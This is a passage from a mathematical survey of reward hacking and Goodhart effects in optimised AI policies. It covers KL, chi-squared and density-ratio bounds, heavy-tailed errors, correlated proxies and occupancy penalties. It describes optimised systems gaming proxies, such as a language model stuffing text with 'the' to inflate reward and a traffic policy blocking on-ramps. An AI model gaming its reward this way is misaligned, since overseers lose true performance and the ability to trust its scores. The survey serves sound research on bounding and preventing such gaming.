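For the grader, with w = 10 and p = 0.01, this is 3.27, more than three times the standard deviation.

| Flawed answers after optimisation | KL (nats) | Bias | Mistaken "bound" | Correct bound |
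|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.041 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.144 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 4.9 | 1.79 | 5.87 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 9.8 | 2.99 | 9.80 |

The correct bound is loose at small budgets, but it is exact when 99 percent of answers are flawed, so no smaller scale would work at every budget.

### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

The derivation fails if E_P[e^{λX}] is infinite for every positive λ, as it is for heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^{tx}P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0, so the probability of large values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Power laws and lognormal distributions are examples.

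They prove that no other derivation could rescue the bound. Given any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, and any two positive numbers M and ε, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε. The construction takes a high threshold t and rescales the part of the distribution above it so that its total probability becomes c/t, for some constant c. Everything below t shrinks slightly to compensate. Values above t contribute at least t × c/t = c to the new mean, however large t is. The cost is at most about

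(c/t) log(1/P(X > t)).

Under heavy tails, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL divergence required tends to zero as t increases. The bias can be any size because c can be any number.

Take the errors from the discussion of density-ratio caps, where the probability of exceeding x is x^(−1.5) and the mean is 3. Setting c = 100 gives:

| Threshold | Probability above it under P | Probability after optimisation | KL (nats) | Bias |
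|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 300 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011 | 300 |
| 10⁸ | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.000013 | 300 |

The density ratio above the threshold rises from ten thousand to a million while the KL divergence falls towards zero. A density-ratio cap with q = 0.01 would have ruled out all three distributions and limited the bias to about 62.

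Kwa and colleagues also show that a language model choosing one token at a time can produce the rescaled distribution, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. The model picks each next token with the probability it would have, given the text so far, if whole answers came from the rescaled distribution. Under heavy tails, therefore, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true objective is light-tailed, the Donsker–Varadhan argument applies to it as well, so its average cannot rise noticeably when the divergence is close to zero, and almost all of the proxy gain is bias. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, by which they mean that optimisation achieves nothing, though the true objective need not end up worse than it started.

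The theorem proves that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, both the reward and the divergence would more likely grow without limit, which could still allow true improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. A model might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, the frequency of answers with huge errors, and the size of those errors. To make the errors larger within the same budget, it has to reduce either quality or frequency. Once rare errors supply most of the reward, reducing their frequency lowers the reward more than reducing the quality of ordinary answers does. This argument is informal, but it does not require the model to stay near zero divergence.

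They did produce the effect on purpose by training a one-billion-parameter language model on a proxy reward. The proxy was a reward model's score, treated as the true objective, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. The training algorithm adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text with slightly too many "the"s, and later wrote text packed with them, while the proxy reward passed a billion. They caution that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

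Clipping also has limits. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. More generally, the error is U − V, so it can be very large even when U has a ceiling, if V can be very low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this point about deployed algorithms, where the upper tail of the error may come almost entirely from the lower tail of the true objective. If V has a heavy lower tail under the reference distribution, the worst-case bias is unlimited even when the proxy is clipped.

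Another remedy is to change the budget. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergences, which for an order α above 1 equal

(1/(α − 1)) log E_P[(Q/P)^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows without limit. At α = 2 it is a function of the chi-squared divergence, which requires only that the errors have finite variance. Zhang and colleagues prove finite limits for errors whose tails fall like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1. These tails lie between the exponential and the power law, and are too heavy for a KL budget to give a finite limit. Under such tails, best-of-n rewards grow at most like (log n)^(1/θ), or (log n)² when θ = 1/2. In experiments with artificially heavy tails and with attacks on the reward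 model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and true reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

### When the true objective still rises

Light tails limit the bias, but the true objective may still fail to improve. Kwa and colleagues therefore also assume that error and true value are independent. They show that if both are light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best penalised system grows without limit as the penalty β shrinks to zero.

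The optimal system weights each outcome by e^{U/β}, which equals e^{V/β} × e^{X/β}. When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. As long as the averages of both factors are finite, the true value V therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on V itself with the same penalty. The only harm from the errors is that they use up some of the KL budget.

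Kwa and colleagues obtain a similar contrast without KL divergence, by supposing that the optimiser keeps only outcomes with a proxy score above a threshold. If the errors' tail falls faster than any exponential, the average true value of the selected outcomes grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value returns to what it was before selection. The proxy score is the sum of the true value and the error. Under a normal distribution, a very high score most likely comes from both being fairly large. Under heavy tails, it most likely comes from one being enormous and the other ordinary, and the enormous one is nearly always the one with the heavier tail.

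They checked this by simulating best-of-n sampling for n up to 65,536. The true value had twice the standard deviation of the error wherever the error's standard deviation was finite. With normal errors, the true value kept rising as n grew. With lognormal or Student's t-distributed errors, it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined in five of six combinations, and peaked much later in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably improved the true value. A developer who tested only small n would have seen steady improvement in most of the heavy-tailed cases.

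Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value V. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every value of V. Strong selection still drives the average true value back to 0, because the very highest scores come from mediocre outcomes with large errors. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the average true value would grow without limit, so making the proxy perfect for the best and worst outcomes removes the benefit of optimising it.

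The bound σ√(2K) holds in this example because its derivation assumes nothing about how X and V are related. An evaluator can still subtract it from the proxy gain, but the difference is no longer guaranteed to stay positive as optimisation continues.

### Weak and strong Goodhart regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang sort similar cases by the correlation between goal and proxy among the top-scoring fraction. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful, with a negative correlation in that fraction.

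A goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with exponential errors is a clear example of the weak form. Once the threshold exceeds every possible true value plus the smallest error, raising it further doesn't change the mix of true values among the selected outcomes, because an exponential error that has passed some level exceeds it by the same average amount whatever the level was.

With power-law errors, the same goal first rises, then falls back to its unoptimised average. An outcome with a low true value needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more it overshoots on average. Among the selected outcomes, those with lower true values therefore tend to have higher scores, so choosing between them by score is counterproductive.

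If the goal has a power-law tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 when the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, and eventually becomes negative when the error's tail is heavier. The negative correlation can require very strong selection to appear. In one example, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the harmful effect appears only when selection keeps about one outcome in four million, so testing at ordinary levels of selection would not reveal it.

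They also construct a case in which the average true value falls without limit as the selected fraction shrinks to zero. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its upper tail is thicker where the true value is worse. Selecting a fixed fraction is still quantilization, so the standard-deviation bound for density-ratio caps applies. Keeping the top 1 percent creates a bias of at most 9.95 standard deviations of the error.

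Majka and El-Mhamdi extended this work to errors that depend on the goal. Dependence alone does not make a light-tailed, positively correlated proxy harmful, as their jointly normal case shows. The relationship between the error and the goal also has to change shape somewhere, as it does in the example with errors only between −1 and 1.

Their heavy-tailed example behaves very differently. The goal is exponential with mean 1, and large errors are most common when the goal is close to zero. Overall, the density of errors falls like x^(−b) from a minimum error of η. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately (η/m)^(b−1). With η = 1, b = 3 and m = 100, the average falls from 1 to about 0.0001. With b = 4 the error has a lighter tail, but the average falls further, to about 0.000001, because extreme errors are tied more closely to outcomes with almost no value.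 Tail thickness is therefore an unreliable guide to harm unless one also knows which outcomes have the large errors.

### Overoptimisation curves and the transfer to true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how proxy and true reward diverge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). In Mroueh's account, they used a "gold" reward to stand in for human preferences and trained proxy reward models to predict it. For both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward rose at first, then fell as the system moved further from its starting point.

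The square root has the same form as the ceiling σ√(2K) for light-tailed rewards. But light-tailed, independent errors should have let the gold reward keep rising, so its decline needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value were dependent, so that answers with large errors tended to be bad. They admit that the original reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

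Mroueh offers a bound on the true gain that takes the proxy's errors into account. Let Q_U be the best penalised system for the proxy and Q_V the best one for the true objective, with the same β. Since Q_U is proportional to Q_V × e^{X/β}, the Donsker–Varadhan argument gives a lower limit on the bias of Q_U:

bias ≥ β log E_{Q_V}[e^{(X−μ)/β}].

By Jensen's inequality, the right-hand side is at least the bias of Q_V. So if the proxy overrates the outcomes that a perfectly directed system would produce, relative to ordinary ones, the system that optimises the proxy is at least as biased.

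Mroueh then assumes that this lower limit is at least δ times the KL divergence of Q_V. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the true gain is at most

σ√(2KL(Q_U‖P)) − δKL(Q_V‖P).

Suppose both divergences are about K, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.25. The ceiling on the true gain rises to 2 at 8 nats and falls back to zero at 32 nats, which reproduces the shape of the gold curve. But the decline comes entirely from the assumption that overrating grows in proportion to KL divergence. Mroueh's result helps explain the curve but doesn't predict where it will turn, since δ depends on errors that can be identified only by using the true reward.

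For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes instead that the proxy is never wrong by more than ε. Replacing the proxy with the true reward then changes the upper bound on gains by at most 2ε times the total variation distance. That limit is 1.39ε at n = 10 and approaches 2ε for large n. The result is reassuring only when the largest possible error is small.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chat model Llama 2. Pythia's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama 2 text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier compatible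 with a truly heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama 2 results because a working chat model is a more realistic reference distribution than random tokens.

Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also ran a search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, against 0.3329 for ordinary output, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Consider a system that behaves as before 99 percent of the time and produces this sequence the other 1 percent. Its KL divergence is about

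0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats,

and its average reward rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. The paper prints 0.02571, which results from adding the two rewards instead of subtracting them. Either way the gain is tiny. For the same 13.35 nats, a developer could keep only the top one in about 630,000 ordinary answers, which would raise a normally distributed reward by almost five standard deviations.

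This is evidence against an easily reachable heavy tail in Starling, but one search is not conclusive. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a better search might find one that is both likelier and higher-scoring. The tests also measured scores, whereas the bound depends on the tails of the errors. Scores can be light-tailed even when errors are heavy-tailed, if the errors cancel against an equally heavy-tailed true value. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual, but it would occur if a reward model gave ordinary scores to a few disastrously bad answers.

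Later measurements are scarce. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, on text that a small Llama model generated for competition mathematics questions. The full distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20 percent well in all nine additional cases the paper plotted. This supports extrapolating to moderately larger samples, but it is weak evidence about one-in-a-million outcomes, which can dominate the worst case.

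Tails are also hard to estimate. One common method, the Hill estimator, averages how far the logarithms of the largest values lie above the logarithm of a cut-off. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates a separate tail for each prompt, explains that a cut-off that keeps too few values makes the estimate noisy, while one that keeps too many includes values from outside the tail. A convincing estimate should stay stable as the cut-off changes, and Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues did not run a parameter-stability analysis.

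Zhou tested estimates of the tail index on automatic toxicity scores. The index is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails with an upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The choice of scale mattered even more. Toxicity probabilities between 0 and 1 gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails, but a score with a maximum of 1 cannot have heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and looked further into the tail, the indices were between −0.18 and 0.

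Even a perfectly estimated tail index of zero would not justify a KL bound. Lognormal errors have a tail index of zero, but their tails are heavy enough that an optimiser could create unlimited bias with almost no KL divergence. A sample of scores cannot show that errors are light-tailed, so an evaluator who wants to use σ√(2K) needs some other reason to believe they are, such as a known limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

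## Chi-squared budgets and correlation with the true objective

An evaluator who cannot show that errors have light tails needs a budget that charges more for large density ratios than KL divergence does. The chi-squared divergence of Q from P is the variance of the density ratio w = Q/P under the reference distribution:

χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²] = E_Q[w] − 1.

KL divergence averages log w over the optimised outcomes, while chi-squared divergence averages w. The earlier outcome whose probability rose from one in a trillion to one in a million adds 0.000014 nats to the KL divergence but adds 1 to the chi-squared divergence.

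### The bound

As with density-ratio caps, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the bias to the standard deviation of the error X times that of w:

bias ≤ σ√χ².

The errors must have a finite variance σ², and Q must not produce anything that has probability zero under P. The shape of the tails doesn't matter otherwise.

In the grader example, raising the share of flawed answers from 1 to 10 percent makes each flawed answer 10 times as likely and each correct answer 0.909 times as likely. The divergence is

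0.09²/0.01 + 0.09²/0.99 = 0.818,

and the bound is 0.995 × √0.818 = 0.9, which is exactly the bias. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality becomes an equality when w rises in a straight line with the error. With only two error values, any increase in the share of flawed answers satisfies this, so the bound is exact at every share from 1 to 100 percent.

Suppose instead that the probability of an error above x is x^(−3) for all x above 1. These errors have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Any positive KL budget allows unlimited bias here, but a chi-squared budget of 1 limits the bias to 0.87. With the earlier tail of x^(−1.5), the variance is infinite and an optimiser can create unlimited bias within any chi-squared budget.

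A density-ratio cap of 1/q implies χ² ≤ 1/q − 1, and a chi-squared budget implies a KL divergence of at most log(1 + χ²). Neither implication works in reverse. A chi-squared budget is therefore stricter than a KL budget and looser than a density-ratio cap. Bounding the bias under it requires knowing more about the errors than under a density-ratio cap, but less than under a KL budget.

### Best-of-16 under three budgets

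Best-of-n gives an outcome of rank u a density ratio of nu^(n−1), which has variance (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.26 for n = 16. The next table assumes that every outcome has the same true value, so selection acts only on the error.

| Budget that best-of-16 satisfies | What the evaluator knows about errors | Limit on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1.84 nats | Sub-Gaussian with scale σ | 1.92σ |
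| Chi-squared divergence of 7.26 | Standard deviation σ | 2.69σ |
| Density-ratio cap of 16 | Standard deviation σ | 3.87σ |

With normal errors, the actual bias is 1.77σ. The cap gives the loosest limit because it also covers a quantilizer with q = 1/16, whose chi-squared divergence is 15.

The chi-squared limit is the same as the one from Li's formula, and no smaller one is valid for an evaluator who knows only σ. An error that grows with the fifteenth power of an outcome's rank produces a bias exactly equal to this limit, 2.69σ. If an evaluator used 1.92σ as the limit without checking the tails, the bias from such an error would exceed it by 40 percent.

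### Correlation as a definition of a good proxy

The bounds so far use the size of the error U − V, which is meaningful only if U and V share a scale. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses correlation instead. It starts from a reference policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. A proxy is "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

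This definition excludes two cases that would otherwise trivially count as reward hacking: optimising the negative of the true reward, which nobody would call a proxy, and finding a policy that is mediocre but still better than the reference. Like Everitt and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues rejected a fixed limit on the error as unrealistic. An r-correlated proxy can be wrong by any amount in states that the reference policy rarely or never visits.

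One example is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

### The theorem

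Let P be the distribution of states and actions under the reference policy, and Q the distribution under the optimised one. Write σ_U and σ_V for the standard deviations of the proxy and true reward under P, and let

g = (E_Q[U] − E_P[U])/σ_U

be the proxy gain in standard deviations. If Q gives zero probability to everything that has zero probability under P, then

(E_Q[V] − E_P[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r)(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

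The proof rescales U and V to u and v, which have mean 0 and variance 1 under P, and applies the chi-squared bound to a different error, u − rv. This is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't predict. It has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r² under P, so its average under Q is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That average also equals g minus r times the true gain in standard deviations, and rearranging gives the theorem.

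When the error is uncorrelated with the true value, σ_U√(1 − r²) equals the standard deviation of the error, and the theorem reduces to the earlier rule of subtracting σ√χ² from the proxy gain. If the grader's true scores have a standard deviation of 2 and are unrelated to the flaw, the correlation between marks and true scores is 0.895. Suppose an optimiser raises the share of flawed answers to 10 percent and changes nothing else. Marks then rise by 0.9 points, or 0.403 standard deviations. The penalty √((1 − r²)χ²) is also 0.403, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least zero, and the actual gain is exactly zero.

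The guarantee is positive only if g/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). The ratio g/√χ² is the correlation between w and the proxy under P. It reaches 1 only if w increases linearly with the proxy score, and it is lower if the optimiser shifts probability in ways that don't raise the score. The ratio must exceed 0.44 when r = 0.9 and 0.87 when r = 0.5.

The factor 1/r might suggest that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. For any fixed Q and g, however, the guarantee rises with r, because the penalty shrinks faster than 1/r does. (The paper's main text states the opposite, but its own lemma shows that the highest possible guarantee rises with r.)

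### Why the theorem counts visited states

P and Q in this theorem are occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted by a factor γ per step. Language model developers usually compare action probabilities instead, which are easier to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the average difference in action probabilities cannot guarantee improvement, no matter how the developer scales it or which of a large family of divergences it uses.

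The counterexample has a good state and an inescapable bad state. The proxy ranks the bad state above the good one, but is right about enough other states to be r-correlated with the true objective. With γ = 0.99, a reference policy that moves from the good state to the bad state with 1 percent probability at each step spends about half of its discounted time in each. Raising that probability to 2 percent increases the share spent in the bad state to about two thirds, although the KL divergence between the policies is only 0.004 nats at each decision. As γ approaches 1, the change in action probabilities needed to produce a shift this large shrinks towards zero.

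The failure depends on averaging the penalty over steps. Summing the discounted KL divergences along the whole path instead gives a total at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so a limit on the total still limits how far the visited states can shift. In the example, the total is about 0.13 nats for each run that starts in one of these two states, while the KL divergence between the shares of time is 0.06 nats.

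Both approaches give the same divergence for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the prompt comes from a fixed dataset and only the answer probabilities can change. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers optimise language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools.

### Experiments with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. Besides traffic, they simulated a pandemic, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdown decisions, and insulin delivery, where it prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health. They also trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. In the fifth setting, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid and also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it.

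The method subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. Nobody can calculate the occupancy ratio directly in large environments, so a second neural network learns to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
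|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy gave a lower true reward than the reference in every setting. Training with the occupancy penalty beat the reference in every setting, while training with the action penalty clearly did so in only three. The tomato result exceeds that of training on the true reward, so the last column is not a strict ceiling.

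Most of the improvement came from using occupancy rather than chi-squared divergence. In the insulin simulation, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, almost as good as −47.6. In the pandemic simulation, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited, ignoring actions. For the chatbot, where occupancy makes no difference, chi-squared gained 0.57 over the reference and KL 0.44.

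These figures use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward, and a developer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength this way. However, occupancy penalties and chi-squared penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice should do less damage.

### Optimising for the worst reward consistent with the proxy

The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues holds for every true reward with correlation r, but a tighter guarantee is possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst-case value and train a policy to maximise it. An imaginary adversary sees the policy and then picks a true reward whose mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy are fixed under the reference policy.

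The answer follows from splitting both sides into two parts. Any true reward the adversary can choose is, after rescaling, ru + √(1 − r²)z, where z has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The optimiser's change w − 1 likewise consists of gu and a remainder, whose variance is χ² − g². The first parts contribute rg to the true gain. The adversary does most damage by pointing z directly against the remainder, so the worst-case true gain in standard deviations is

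rg − √(1 − r²)√(χ² − g²).

Therefore, only movement that doesn't raise the proxy reduces the guarantee. The guarantee is positive in exactly the same cases as the earlier one, but the improvement it guarantees in those cases is larger. The next table shows the highest possible guarantees in units of σ_V√χ². They occur when all the movement raises the proxy.

| Correlation r | g/√χ² needed for any guarantee | Highest guarantee, Laidlaw and colleagues | Highest guarantee, Liu and colleagues |
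|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies in the same five settings. They report better worst-case returns than with occupancy-penalised training, and competitive true and proxy rewards. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, though the averages were closer together at low correlations.

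A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time, with non-negative weights. This assumption rules out bizarre adversarial rewards, and a designer can see from the worst-case weights which features a policy might exploit. This version performed best when the assumption held, but worse when the true reward used features absent from training.

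The worst-case comparison favours the max-min method because that method optimises worst-case return. Liu and colleagues chose r by trying several values in each setting and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. This procedure doesn't estimate the actual correlation. If the actual correlation is lower than the chosen r, the policy's true reward can fall below the supposed worst case.

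They also found that policies trained with the original occupancy penalty visited some states and actions that the reference policy never did, where neither guarantee applies. The network that estimates the density ratio was trained too little to penalise these visits properly, and training it longer made them much rarer. The worst-case returns exclude runs with such visits, and the paper reports their frequency separately.

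### A stopping rule based on angles

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues had already found a geometric version of the same condition in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In an environment with finitely many states and actions, each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a polytope, and each reward function defines a direction in which its return increases fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how far the two rewards disagree. When θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

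If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid and can only slide along it. The proxy then rises more slowly per unit of distance, and the true reward may fall. This explains why the true reward often rises and then falls.

Suppose an optimiser moves from one policy to another. Some reward within angle θ of the proxy gets worse if and only if

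proxy gain/distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector,

where distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures, and the vector's length excludes any component that doesn't affect how policies compare. With θ = 30 degrees, a developer should therefore stop when a step gains less than half of what an equally long step straight in the proxy's direction would. If the gain per unit of distance only ever falls during training, stopping there gives the best worst-case true reward of any point along the path.

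If r = cos θ, then sin θ = √(1 − r²), so the test has the same form as the condition g > √(1 − r²)√χ². Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for choosing among all policies, which rewards the component of the occupancy measure along the proxy's direction and penalises the perpendicular component with weight tan θ. Dividing the max-min formula by r gives an objective of the same form.

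The two approaches measure distance differently. Chi-squared divergence divides each squared change in probability by the reference probability, so the same change counts for more in a rare state. An evaluator can estimate r by judging a sample from the reference policy, but learns nothing about states that policy never visits. Straight-line distance weights rare and common states equally and allows the optimiser to enter states the reference policy never visits. However, someone must then bound the angle between the two rewards over all states, including those nobody has observed.

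Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls. But it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

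### Best-of-n when the mean squared error is small

Developers often fit a reward model by minimising its mean squared error on samples from the reference distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if this error is at most a fraction f of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the reward model and the true reward is at least 1 − f. A slightly sharper version of their argument raises this bound to √(1 − f), so a reward model with an error of 19 percent of the variance has a correlation of at least 0.9.

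Even so, drawing more samples eventually destroys the guarantee. The next table assumes normally distributed proxy scores and gives gains in standard deviations.

| n | Proxy gain | √χ² | Correlation needed for a guarantee | Guaranteed true gain at r = 0.9 | True gain if jointly normal, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
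| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 | −0.60 | 2.26 |

The guarantee is highest at about n = 8. Beyond that, the proxy gain grows very slowly while √χ² grows roughly as √(n/2). If the proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the true reward keeps rising even as the guarantee falls, but an evaluator can't determine from the correlation alone whether they are jointly normal.

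The same effect limits how close best-of-n can come to a better policy. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the reward model under P, and let scores lie between 0 and 1. Compare best-of-n with any target policy that makes no outcome more than M times as likely as P does. Regret is the target's average true value minus that of best-of-n, and it is at most

s√M + (1 − 1/M)ⁿ + sn/√(2n − 1).

The first term covers cases where the reward model underrates what the target would produce. The second is the chance that best-of-n has drawn too few samples to match the target's score. If each draw x is accepted with probability w*(x)/M, where w* is the target's density ratio, then an accepted draw follows the target's distribution, and best-of-n scores at least as high as that draw. All n draws are rejected with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. The third term is the most that the reward model can overrate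 what best-of-n selects, and follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the raw error.

With s = 0.02 and M = 10, the limit on regret is 0.46 at n = 10, falls to 0.17 at n = 45, and rises to 0.51 at n = 1,000. Drawing more samples helps until best-of-n can match the target's score, and after that it only selects more strongly for the reward model's errors.

The loss can grow this fast. For any n, suppose a fraction 1/n of outcomes are truly worse than the others by s√n, but the reward model scores them very slightly higher. The root-mean-square error is still about s. Best-of-n returns one of these worse outcomes at least 63 percent of the time, so its average loss is at least 0.63s√n. A selection rule that held the chi-squared divergence fixed as the number of draws grew, a form of pessimistic scoring, would bound the loss caused by overrating.

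### When the reference policy is weak

All of these guarantees are about improvement over the reference policy, so if that policy is poor, the optimised policy can satisfy them and still be useless. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is within k standard deviations of the best possible true reward, the optimised policy's shortfall is at most k minus the guaranteed gain. This bound is weak when k is large and the gain is small.

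Starting from a weak reference policy also makes the guaranteed gain harder to obtain, because good behaviour is rarer under it and takes stronger selection to reach. With normally distributed proxy scores, keeping the top tenth of outcomes gives a guarantee only if the correlation exceeds 0.81. Keeping the top hundredth requires 0.96, and the top millionth more than 0.9999. If good behaviour never occurs under the reference policy, no correlation is enough.

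Laidlaw and colleagues also construct, for every r below 1, an environment where some policy beats the reference on both proxy and true reward, yet no policy has a positive guarantee. For every such r, they construct another environment where maximising the guarantee produces the best possible policy. The correlation alone therefore doesn't tell a developer whether the method can improve on the reference. It ensures only that the optimised policy is no worse than the reference, which using the reference policy would also ensure.

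The experiments partly support this objection. In the insulin and traffic simulations, the occupancy penalty recovered about 85 percent of the difference between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. It recovered only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation, where the distance between those two policies was much larger relative to what the penalty allowed.

The objection is weaker for a chatbot whose reference model already writes good answers, because the developer may want only modest selection. A developer with a weaker reference could work in rounds, each time taking the improved policy as the new reference, measuring the correlation again on its behaviour, and optimising from there. The guaranteed gains add up as long as each round's guarantee is positive. But each round needs new judgements of the true objective, because the new policy visits different states from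 those on which the old correlation was measured.

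## What the optimiser can learn about the metric's errors

The budgets so far limit how far an optimiser moves from the reference distribution. Another kind limits how much information the optimiser has about the metric's errors, because its choice creates bias only to the extent that it depends on those errors. Suppose 100 models take the same test, and luck raises some scores and lowers others. The top scorer was probably lucky, but a model chosen before seeing any results has an expected luck of zero, however unusual that model is.

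### The information bound

Russo and Zou (2015) quantify this dependence in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* Let Xᵢ be the error in candidate i's score, and let T be the chosen candidate. Suppose each error has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. Let Q be the joint distribution of the choice and the errors, and let P be the distribution in which each candidate is chosen just as often, but independently of the errors. The mutual information I between the choice and the errors is the KL divergence of Q from P. It is zero when the choice is independent of the errors.

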